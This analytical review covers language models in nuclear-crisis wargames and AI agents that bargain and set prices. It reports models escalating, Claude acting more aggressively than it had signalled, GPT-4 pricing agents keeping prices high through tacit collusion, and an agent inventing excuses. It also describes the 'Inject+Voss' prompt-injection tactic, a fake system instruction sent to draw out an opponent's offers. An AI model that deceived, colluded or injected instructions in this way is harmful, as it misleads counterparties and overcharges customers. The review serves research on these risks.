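| 125 to 350 | Four nuclear warnings, from a public statement to a direct threat |
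| 450 to 725 | Three levels of limited nuclear attack |
| 850 and 950 | Two threats of an all-out nuclear strike |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centers |

Turn 19 of a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini shows how the phases fit together. The scenario warned that the enemy was plotting to overthrow the government, and the game was due to end after turn 20. GPT-5.2 was behind on territory, which decides the winner, and predicted that Gemini would widen its nuclear attacks. It publicly signaled a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes (725) and privately chose the same move, specifying that the strikes would avoid population centers. GPT-5.2 had just threatened a nuclear attack and then launched only a conventional one, so Gemini predicted an all-out conventional war. One of the game's random accidents then turned GPT-5.2's move into full nuclear war (1000), and the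 game ended.

### Deadlines, signals and forecasts

Payne ran nine games with no deadline except a general 40-turn limit, and twelve in which the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The win–loss records below exclude games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Record without a deadline | Record with a deadline | Moves that matched the signal | Average forecast error, in points |
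|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 72% | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 75% | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 50% | 149 |

With so few games, luck could explain some of the reversal. If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's six wins would still be split at least this unevenly between games with and without deadlines about 6% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for the change in its moves. It reached 450 or above in only one of six appearances without a deadline, but in all eight appearances with a deadline (its game against itself counts as two appearances).

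But the deadline scenarios also had more desperate stories. In one, each player reads that the side that strikes first will probably survive and that success requires "decisive nuclear action." In another, defeat means prison or execution for the country's leaders. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the story. His most direct evidence that the deadline itself matters is that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the software did not enforce the deadline.

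Payne's claims about deception need more caution. Claude matched its signals in 84% of its moves below 200, but 60% to 70% of its higher moves were more aggressive than it had announced. He interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Some of the pattern would appear without any strategy, because he sorts the moves by how aggressive they were, and the most aggressive moves are the most likely to exceed a signal. Accidents may also contribute. On turn 19, for example, GPT-5.2 did exactly what it had announced, yet Payne lists its signal as 725 and its action as 1000.

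The rules also left little room for deception. According to the paper's appendix, players see a signal only on the following turn, together with the move it accompanied, so a false signal can't mislead an opponent about that move. It can affect the sender's reputation, and a conditional threat can still influence later turns. Claude still wrote as if it meant to deceive. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's own summary of the study, quotes its explanation that a "dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation" by its opponent.

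The forecasts were reasonably good on average, but the scoring is generous. Payne counts a forecast as accurate if it falls within 50 points, and he uses the same margin to decide whether a move matched its signal. A signal of large military exercises (40) followed by a full-scale assault (80) would therefore count as a match.

Some of the worst forecasts came near deadlines. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory and assessed GPT-5.2's resolve as weakening. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would conduct a nuclear test as a show of strength, but GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won.

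### What the 95% counts

The paper reports 95% (20 of 21 games) for two different measures. In one passage, it is the share of games in which both sides made a nuclear signal, meaning any move at 125 or above. In another, it is the share with "tactical nuclear use," meaning a move at 450 or above by either side.

News accounts vary accordingly. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the first meaning in its headline but quotes Payne using the second. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports only that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75%, roughly the average of the per-player rates for Claude (86%), Gemini (79%) and GPT-5.2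 (64%).

The 95% figure may be too high even as a measure of use. The moves at 850 and 950 are threats, but they count as use because they are above 450. Payne mentions three occasions when a player made such a threat before anyone had fired a nuclear weapon. An accident could also turn a direct threat (350) into a tactical strike (450). Models may therefore have deliberately used nuclear weapons in fewer than 20 games, though the number must still be high.

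Reaching 450 or above looks less common when counted by move instead of by game. The models made about 650 moves, and only 28 moves before the last turn of a game reached that level. Even if every player's final move had too, such moves would make up about 11% of the total.

### How the rules reward escalation

After each turn, the player with the more aggressive move gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves' numbers, and a lead of five points wins the game. A player who announces that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" (125) therefore gains territory against one who launches an all-out conventional war (100), even though the announcement would not stop the attack in a real war.

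Using a nuclear weapon also makes later threats count for more. When the software calculates who gained territory, it counts a threat to destroy cities (850) as only 350 until someone has used a nuclear weapon, and as the full 850 afterwards.

Concessions lose ground, and a player who proposes a ceasefire (−15) loses more than one who returns to the starting positions (0). The opponent can't accept the proposal and end the crisis, because a game can end only in a knockout, a surrender, mutual nuclear war or the expiry of time. The models didn't see the numbers, but they saw the territorial balance and could learn which actions changed it. The scenarios also discouraged concessions. One warns that allies will defect if the leader backs down.

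No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest move any of them made was to return to the starting positions, which happened 45 times. The rules penalized every concession, so this is much less puzzling than Payne suggests when he calls it "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming." His finding that opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves is also much less puzzling, since backing down usually meant losing territory.

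Accidents pushed the games further up the ladder. Any move at 125 or above had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of an accident, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. An accident always raised the move, by one to three steps. There were 46 accidents in 18 of the 21 games. Only the player who had the accident knew about it. The prompts invited the models to consider telling their opponent that an escalation was unintended, but none did.

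Full nuclear war (1000) occurred three times, twice because of accidents. One of those two was GPT-5.2's strike on turn 19. In the other, an accident raised GPT-5.2's final warning (950) by one step. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game. Payne reports all this but also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing to reach 1000," which its choices don't support. Including accidents is reasonable, since they happen in real crises, but real accidents can also reduce the violence, as when an order never arrives or a missile fails to launch.

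Payne's finding about how the models discussed nuclear weapons depends less on the scoring. They described tactical nuclear strikes as ordinary tools of pressure, with little sign of the horror that has surrounded nuclear weapons since 1945. However, people might sound much the same when they know they are playing a game, and Payne had no human players for comparison.

### Three explanations

Payne attributes the escalation mainly to the models themselves. In the scenario about wavering allies, Claude and Gemini reached 850 within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without exceeding 125. Since the rules were the same, the models must have made some difference. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model toward answers that people rate highly, but he admits that nobody outside OpenAI can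 confirm this. The restraint apparently gave way under a deadline.

Some of a model's apparent personality comes from the role it plays. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because it cultivated a reputation for unpredictability, but the briefing describes Premier Beta as unpredictable. Claude also wrote about using its "unpredictable reputation" when it played Beta. Gemini did this about twice as often as Claude, and GPT-5.2 never did, so the role doesn't explain all of the difference between the models.

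Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suggest that the models' behavior comes from their training texts. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private, so training sets can't include them. A model trained on the public record will therefore have learned from many arguments for escalation and comparatively few for accepting a limited defeat. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why models presumably trained on much of the same literature played so differently, or why GPT-5.2 changed when it faced a deadline.

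The third explanation is that the game's objectives cause the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame with AI players. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, were in a military crisis over a border. The players set their own goals and could propose any move. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons.

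The players could propose any move in all three versions, so the lack of a menu can't explain the change in the last version. The instruction to Red probably explains it, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't distinguish between the explanations from their results.

A larger study suggests that models don't often choose nuclear use just because it is on a list of options. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of five responses to each of 76 crises. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, and none chose actual use more than 1.9% of the time. The eight included GPT-5.2, which was also in Payne's study.

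These rates are closer to Payne's than they look, because each player in a wargame has many chances to escalate. His games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 moves. If each move had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45% of games would include at least one strike.

Jensen and colleagues also found support for more than one explanation. The models differed, as Payne would expect. Framing mattered too, since three of the eight chose nuclear options more often when the question included extra sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was possible.

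*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested the same kind of decision in English and Japanese, and its results offer evidence for the role of training texts. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may well encourage more restraint, but changing the language can also alter how closely a model follows its instructions.

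### An experiment to separate them

League and Dawson propose an experiment with one scenario and one fixed version of a model. It would vary whether players choose moves from a menu or propose their own, and whether they set their own goals or receive them from the game. Existing studies cover three of the four combinations, but with different models and scenarios.

| | Players set their own goals | The game sets the goals |
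|---|---|---|
| **Players propose any move** | League and Dawson's first two versions: no war | Their third version: nuclear use |
| **Players choose from a menu** | Missing from both studies | Payne's study: frequent nuclear use |

If nuclear use is common whenever the game sets the goals and rare otherwise, those goals are the main cause. If it depends instead on the menu of options, the results of studies like Payne's partly reflect the options offered. If it is common in all four combinations, the cause is probably the model or its training.

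League and Dawson estimate that this would take a few hundred runs. Running each combination 75 times would probably reveal a difference of 25 percentage points in how often players used nuclear weapons.

The experiment couldn't separate Payne's explanation from Panda and Reddie's, because a single model has only one set of training texts. To do that, researchers would have to compare versions of one model that had learned from different texts, or test it before and after developers trained it on human ratings. The explanations may all be partly right. A model could learn its arguments for escalation from books and use them mainly when someone tells it to win.

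When moves are open-ended, someone has to decide what each one achieves. If a model does this, its assumptions about war can shape the result. *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026) calls one version of this danger "escalation-through-adjudication." A menu of moves with fixed scoring is cruder, but outsiders can inspect its rules, as they can with Payne's.

### Repeating history

A model may also repeat history instead of responding to the game, much as some models reproduced textbook answers in small matrix games. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game. A model that does this is of little use for studying future crises. League and Dawson suggest starting from an accurate historical scenario and changing it step by step to find when a model stops following the historical record.

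Payne's countries resemble the Cold War powers closely enough to raise the same worry. He replies that models copying the Cold War would have ended their crises without using nuclear weapons, as the real leaders did, and that his three models wouldn't have played so differently from one another. This is a good answer to the charge that the models repeated events, but they could still have repeated arguments from the strategic literature, which contains many hypothetical nuclear wars.

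### Earlier wargames and human players

Payne's study followed two influential ones from 2024, both of which used models that are now very old. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models. Eight fictional nations, each run by a model, chose from 27 preset actions over 14 simulated days, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Arms races often developed, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

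*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional confrontation between the US and China near the Taiwan Strait. The experts worked in 21 teams that advised the US president. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the same game separately, simulating the discussion within each team. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8.

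The models escalated more readily than the experts on the first of the two moves, for example by letting an experimental AI weapon select targets. But they became less aggressive, and less like the human teams, when they stated a decision without first simulating a discussion.

The simulated discussions were also a poor imitation of human ones. The imaginary players rarely disagreed, and describing all of them as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" had no detectable effect on their choices. Commanders would therefore have learned very little about how different kinds of leaders would behave. Newer models may follow such descriptions better.

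*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025, in which fifteen military representatives from twelve NATO countries faced Russia, played by ChatGPT 4.0. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged media footage that presented Norway as the aggressor. This split the NATO players between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who urged restraint.

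The model never made a nuclear threat. Experts on Russia thought it was too logical and measured to be convincing, since Russian leaders sometimes respond to small slights with disproportionate force. The designers had instructed it to count the risks of escalation against each option, which probably explains much of its caution. This fits League and Dawson's view that the setup matters a great deal, though the crisis was also much milder than Payne's.

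The model also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland, and justified an exclusion zone by citing a maritime safety treaty that does not provide for one. The Latvian representative caught the second error during play. A single game with no human team playing Russia can't show whether the model was a better or worse opponent than an experienced officer.

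### From wargames to military decisions

Language models already assist with some military planning, including defining problems and analyzing missions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. It warns that even these seemingly unrelated uses can indirectly affect nuclear decisions. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that the United States and other governments are adopting AI rapidly, and argues that AI should not make nuclear decisions. Scale AI helped build the benchmark that Jensen and colleagues describe.

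Wargames are already useful for research on the models themselves. They showed that GPT-5.2's behavior changed under deadlines, which a tester who used only open-ended scenarios would have missed. They are much less useful for studying people. Panda and Reddie argue that wargames exist to study human judgment, so a game without human players can't show how human leaders would behave in a crisis.

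Models can help train officers if someone checks the models' output. Players in the Arctic game faced specific, difficult dilemmas, and a game master could correct a false claim about gas exports before it misled anyone. Panda and Reddie would keep people as the players and use models to write scenarios, suggest how an adversary might respond, and analyze the notes afterwards. None of these tasks requires a model to predict accurately what a real government would do.

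Advice during a real crisis is riskier. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, the model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the escalation prompts. An officer who asks once would not know that asking again might produce a different recommendation. League and Dawson's experience also suggests that an officer who asks how to settle a dispute on favorable terms may get far more dangerous options than one who asks how to handle it.

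No study here supports letting a model make the decision. *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* goes further and argues that wargames involving language models should not inform planning or crisis response without a safety case, a documented, auditable argument that the system is safe for that use. It recommends that, for now, open-ended wargames be used only to look for failures in models that might influence decisions.

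According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel have said in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Those commitments concern the final decision, but a model can influence that decision much earlier. If staff use a model to draft a president's options and it leaves out a workable compromise, the president may never consider that compromise.

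## Bargaining and price setting by AI agents

The rules of Payne's crisis games penalized every concession, but in a sale a concession often lets both sides benefit. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), and some sellers let models set their prices. A test that scores such an agent only on what it gains for its owner will miss any harm to the other party or to people outside the deal.

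Suppose a seller will take no less than 60 for a used bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than 100. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their gains always add up to 40. At 80, each gains 20. At 95, the seller gains 35 and the buyer 5. If they can't agree, neither gains anything, so haggling determines both whether there is a deal and how they split the 40.

To create more value, they need something else to trade. If delivery tomorrow is worth 12 to the buyer and costs the seller 4, including it raises their total gain to 48. At a price of 88 with delivery, each gains 24. They will probably miss this deal if the seller never asks when the buyer needs the bicycle.

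If a second seller offers an identical bicycle with the same minimum and the two compete, each has a reason to undercut the other, and the price falls toward 60. If both hold out for 95 instead, the sellers do better as a group, but the buyer gains only 5. Cooperation between agents can therefore be good or bad, depending on who it leaves worse off.

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, was an early agent that combined talking with planning. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. A planning program predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, describe its play as human-level. Cicero's planner had fixed rules and a list of legal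 moves, which a company negotiating with a supplier does not have. In most newer experiments, the language model also does the planning.

### A contest between negotiating agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) reports on a contest at MIT in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on the same model, so only the instructions differed. In the final round, they negotiated a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. The rental contract and job offer covered several issues, so an agent could give way on one in return for a gain on another. The agents completed 180,098 negotiations, including those in a preliminary round. The researchers scored the agents on the value they claimed, the value they created, how satisfied they left the other side, and how few turns they took.

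GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and attentive to the other side's needs) and for dominance (pressing one's own case firmly). An agent could score high on both.

Warm agents earned more overall than cold agents, mostly because they reached more deals. When they did reach a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents on the rental and job contracts. In the bicycle example, a friendly seller who settles for 75 and closes nine sales in ten gains an average of 13.5 per negotiation, while a tough seller who gets 90 but closes only four in ten gains 12.

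In the chair negotiation, dominant agents claimed more value than submissive ones, even when failed deals were counted. The title of MIT Sloan's announcement nonetheless suggests that toughness fails. The announcement's example is an agent called "The Art of the Deal," which was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and whose opponents routinely walked away. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0," was told to put building rapport above everything else, then to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well at both claiming and creating value.

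These results are correlations, because people chose their own instructions. Someone who writes a warm prompt may also write a better prompt in other ways. The agents also had no memory of earlier meetings, so treating an opponent badly could not affect later negotiations with it.

The overall winner, "NegoMate," prepared in writing before each negotiation. It ranked its goals, set the point at which it would walk away, and considered what the other side might want, and it kept all this hidden, as instructed. Another agent, "Inject+Voss," tricked its opponent into revealing the same kind of information. It sent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from opening to best and final, and falsely promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. This is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to a model in text that it should treat only as information. The agent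 was among the best at claiming value but among the worst at leaving the other side satisfied. Its developer reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation tools to large corporations.

### Learning how an opponent bargains

A company may negotiate with the same supplier every year, so an agent that learns from earlier rounds would be useful. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate a sale 20 times with a record of every earlier round. The item cost the seller 43, and the buyer could pay up to 63. The agents mostly did no better in the last five rounds than in the first five.

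This is weaker evidence of a failure to learn than it seems. Each deal creates 20 for the two copies to divide, so neither one's share would grow if both learned equally well. The researchers' other experiments are better evidence because only one side received extra help.

Their method adapts fictitious play, an old idea from game theory. A player counts how often the opponent has made each move, treats those frequencies as a forecast, and plays a best response to it. If an opponent has accepted a certain offer in 6 of 10 rounds, the forecast is a 60% chance of acceptance. Counting doesn't work for free conversation, because people and models rarely send exactly the same message twice. So Liu and colleagues replaced the count with an imitation:

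1. A model reads the earlier negotiations, summarizes the opponent's habits, and then plays the part of the opponent.
2. The agent thinks of five different strategies and writes a message for each.
3. For each message, the software plays out the rest of the negotiation between the agent and the imitation opponent.
4. The agent sends the message that led to the best simulated result.

When it is unclear how the opponent would reply, the imitation is instructed to lean toward replies that favor the agent. This encourages the agent to try offers it might otherwise rule out.

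The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 in two roles in each of two games. The method raised the average result in all twelve combinations and did better than the alternatives they tried in eleven. However, each average comes from only ten runs, and some of the leads are tiny. Turning on the models' ordinary reasoning raised the average in four of the eight combinations where that was possible. Reasoning about the specific opponent seems to help more than simply reasoning for longer.

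In the sale, the method benefits one side at the other's expense, unless it rescues a deal that would have failed. The second game leaves more room for both sides to gain. Each agent holds 25 units of a resource it values at 0.5 each and 5 units of one it values at 2.5 each, and the other agent's values are the reverse. Swapping one unit for one gives each side a gain of 2, and swapping all 25 gives each side a gain of 50. The combined gains were highest when both agents simulated their opponents, so the method can also help agents create value.

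### Agents that traded for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents by having them trade people's actual belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without checking with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees then handed over the goods.

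Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. The version whose deals were honored used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In two of the others, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Across versions, Opus agents sold the same items for $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents and bought them for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent in another version sold it to the same buyer for $38.

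People hardly noticed the difference. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant balanced, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they compared the results without knowing which model had produced which, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance would often produce. A couple of dollars per item is easy to overlook when the items differ too, but it would add up over hundreds of purchases.

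People exchanged goods only in the all-Opus market, so nobody lost money to a stronger model. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered. Anthropic sells both models, so it benefits if customers think the stronger one is worth paying for. Still, the result is plausible, because in the negotiation that Shadarevian and colleagues built, models that were better at card games also earned more for themselves.

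Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for sellers' asking prices. Bargaining style did matter in the MIT contest, but that contest was far larger, so it could detect smaller effects, and its agents couldn't differ in model quality.

### Two sellers who never talk

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) studied how language models set prices for competing firms. In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents sold similar products for 300 rounds. In every round, each agent received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn, and chose a price. It could not communicate with the other agent and was not told that its competitor was a computer. Its main instruction was to maximize long-run profit.

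Each unit costs 1 to make. When two firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first sells this many units:

q₁ = 100 × exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 at the end represents customers who buy from neither firm. The table applies the formula to three situations.

| | Prices | Units sold | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) | 1.47 and 1.47 | 47 and 47 | 22.3 and 22.3 |
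| One owner controls both firms | 1.92 and 1.92 | 37 and 37 | 33.8 and 33.8 |
| One firm undercuts the other | 1.65 and 1.92 | 63 and 21 | 41.0 and 19.7 |

Undercutting earns a firm about 7 extra in one round. If its rival then cuts prices too and both end up charging the competitive price, each loses about 11 in every round that follows. Firms that expect this may keep prices high without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion. Customers then pay more, and some stop buying.

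The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher with the first version, and the firms' combined profits came close to what they would earn under a single owner. No instruction mentioned collusion, but an agent told not to undermine profitability may be reluctant to try price cuts.

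### Why the prices stayed high

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' notes mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether these sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a single sentence, and let it choose a price again. On average, the price rose by 0.039 when the sentence was about avoiding a price war and fell by 0.038 when it was about undercutting. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The sentences did affect prices, but by less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive price and the single owner's price.

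The agents also responded to each other's prices. In the runs with higher prices, a cut of 0.10 by one agent led to a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next round, and the effect then faded. The researchers describe this as consistent with rewards and punishments, but punishment this mild wouldn't make undercutting unprofitable. By a rough calculation from their estimates, an agent that kept its price at 1.65 would eventually bring its rival's price down from 1.92 to about 1.87, and would keep earning about 39 a round instead of 33.8. These estimates are averages and may hide harsher reactions to large cuts. If they don't, prices stayed high partly because neither agent discovered that undercutting was profitable.

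This affects how long the high prices would last. A rival that experimented more boldly with price cuts might bring prices down, unless the other firms really do punish such cuts, in which case they can keep prices high.

### Pricing by newer models

More than two years after the original experiment, Fish and colleagues repeated it with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The median price was 1.72, about halfway between the competitive price and the single owner's, and average profit was 27.2, so better reasoning had not restored competition. A follow-up by the same team found the same tendency toward high prices, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models. The team also cites an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models used their ability to communicate to collude.

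The pattern extends to auctions. When two bidders value an item equally and the winner pays their own bid, competition should push both bids up to the full value and leave no profit. GPT-4 agents kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit when told in their instructions that lower bids bring higher profits, and 0.6% when told that higher bids win more often. A business could easily write either instruction without thinking about competition.

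Evidence from real markets so far concerns older pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarizes a study of German gas stations that found profit margins in local two-firm markets rose after both firms adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Language models may have similar effects, but most real markets have more than two sellers, and high prices attract new ones. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated market leaves out many of these complications. Although the experiments are good evidence that the danger exists, they provide only a poor estimate of how much it would cost shoppers.

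### When the best joint choice is risky

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios in which two parties' choices affect each other. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from a public list of AI risks, matching each to a simple game. In one, a defense minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment while a rival makes the same choice. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which limiting the weapons is cooperating and speeding up deployment is defecting.

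Each model played against a copy of itself. An outcome counted as a success if it gave the two parties the highest combined payoff, and the models failed in 39% of cases. The table shows success rates for five of the six games, including those of two models that differed widely. The sixth game has no conflict, and nearly every model succeeded in it.

| Game | What makes it hard | All models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
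|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each gains by defecting | 47% | 98% | 2% |
| Chicken | Backing down costs something, but a clash is worst | 77% | 92% | 54% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to match but prefer different options | 47% | 68% | 50% |
| Stag Hunt | The best result needs both to take a risk | 57% | 70% | 20% |
| Coordination | Both must pick the same option | 80% | 91% | 88% |

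The 39% combines different kinds of failure. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players who can't communicate and choose by coin toss will match half the time, so a rate of 47% is weak evidence of the models' willingness to do harm. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a minister who limits weapons when the other side doesn't gets the worst result for the country, and some people would call that choice the mistake.

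The score also counts only the two parties' payoffs. Two sellers who keep their prices high are cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they would score well unless the score included their customers' payoffs. A model trained to cooperate with other agents could therefore score well here and still be a poor choice for setting prices.

The models' choices also depended on how the games were presented. Adding explicit payoffs to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories lowered the success rate by 10.6 percentage points on average. When given only the payoffs, without a story, models defected in about 91% of Prisoner's Dilemma games. A business agent that works mainly with figures might therefore behave more selfishly than one that reads about the people involved.

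The best remedy, a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side, raised the success rate across six models from 62% to about 93%, though much of that gain may come from models simply doing as the mediator suggests. Binding contracts raised the rate by only 3 points, and in the game of Chicken they backfired. When a model learned that the other side would back down, it often pressed ahead, and clashes rose from 6% to 38%.

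### Who answers for an agent

Anthropic goes too far in writing that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet," because existing law can already assign responsibility for an AI's false statements. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for false fare information its chatbot had given a customer, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same reasoning would easily cover "Inject+Voss," because a person wrote its false assurance into the instructions.

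Agents sometimes make false statements that nobody told them to make. In Anthropic's market, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new place. That excuse was harmless, but a similar invention about a car's accident history could cost the buyer thousands of dollars. It makes sense to hold the agent's owner responsible for these falsehoods as well, since the owner chose to use the agent and keeps the money, while the buyer can't check the agent's instructions.

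Tacit collusion is harder to deal with because it may involve neither a false statement nor an agreement. *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that antitrust law generally requires an agreement. Fish and colleagues imagine a merchant who asks a chatbot whether it would collude with other sellers. GPT-4's answer was no, yet agents built on it kept prices high. Several merchants could each ask this question in good faith and still overcharge their customers.

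US officials have signaled that ignorance will be a weak excuse. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in 2026, in remarks that Fish and colleagues quote, that "'the model did it' is not compliance." He was describing what a serious compliance program requires, which doesn't settle whether high prices without an agreement are illegal. A duty to test pricing agents before using them would be more practical than trying to prove a model's intent. But a seller can't test its agent against its rivals' private systems, so regulators or model developers would have to run some of the tests.

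### What a test of one agent misses

Before their main experiment, Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices for a firm with no competitor. Within 100 rounds, the firm was earning almost the highest possible profit, while the other models they tried did much worse. The harm to customers appeared only when the researchers gave GPT-4 a competitor.

Testing a model against copies of itself can also give misleading results. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the success rate was 6 points lower on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss. Similarly, a seller's agent that does well against its own copy may reveal its lowest price to the first opponent that phrases its request as a system instruction.

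Arumugam and colleagues tried to build these concerns into training. Their method rewards an agent for its payoff and subtracts penalties for how much hostile opponents can take from it, how readily it goes along with collusive partners, and how much harm it does to others. They applied it to two small models of about 4 billion parameters in five games and report that it made the agents safer than the original models in four of them. The penalties depend on fixed lists of opponents, so a good score means only that no opponent on the lists exposed a problem. For a pricing agent, the lists should include a copy of the agent itself, because a competitor may have bought the same model.
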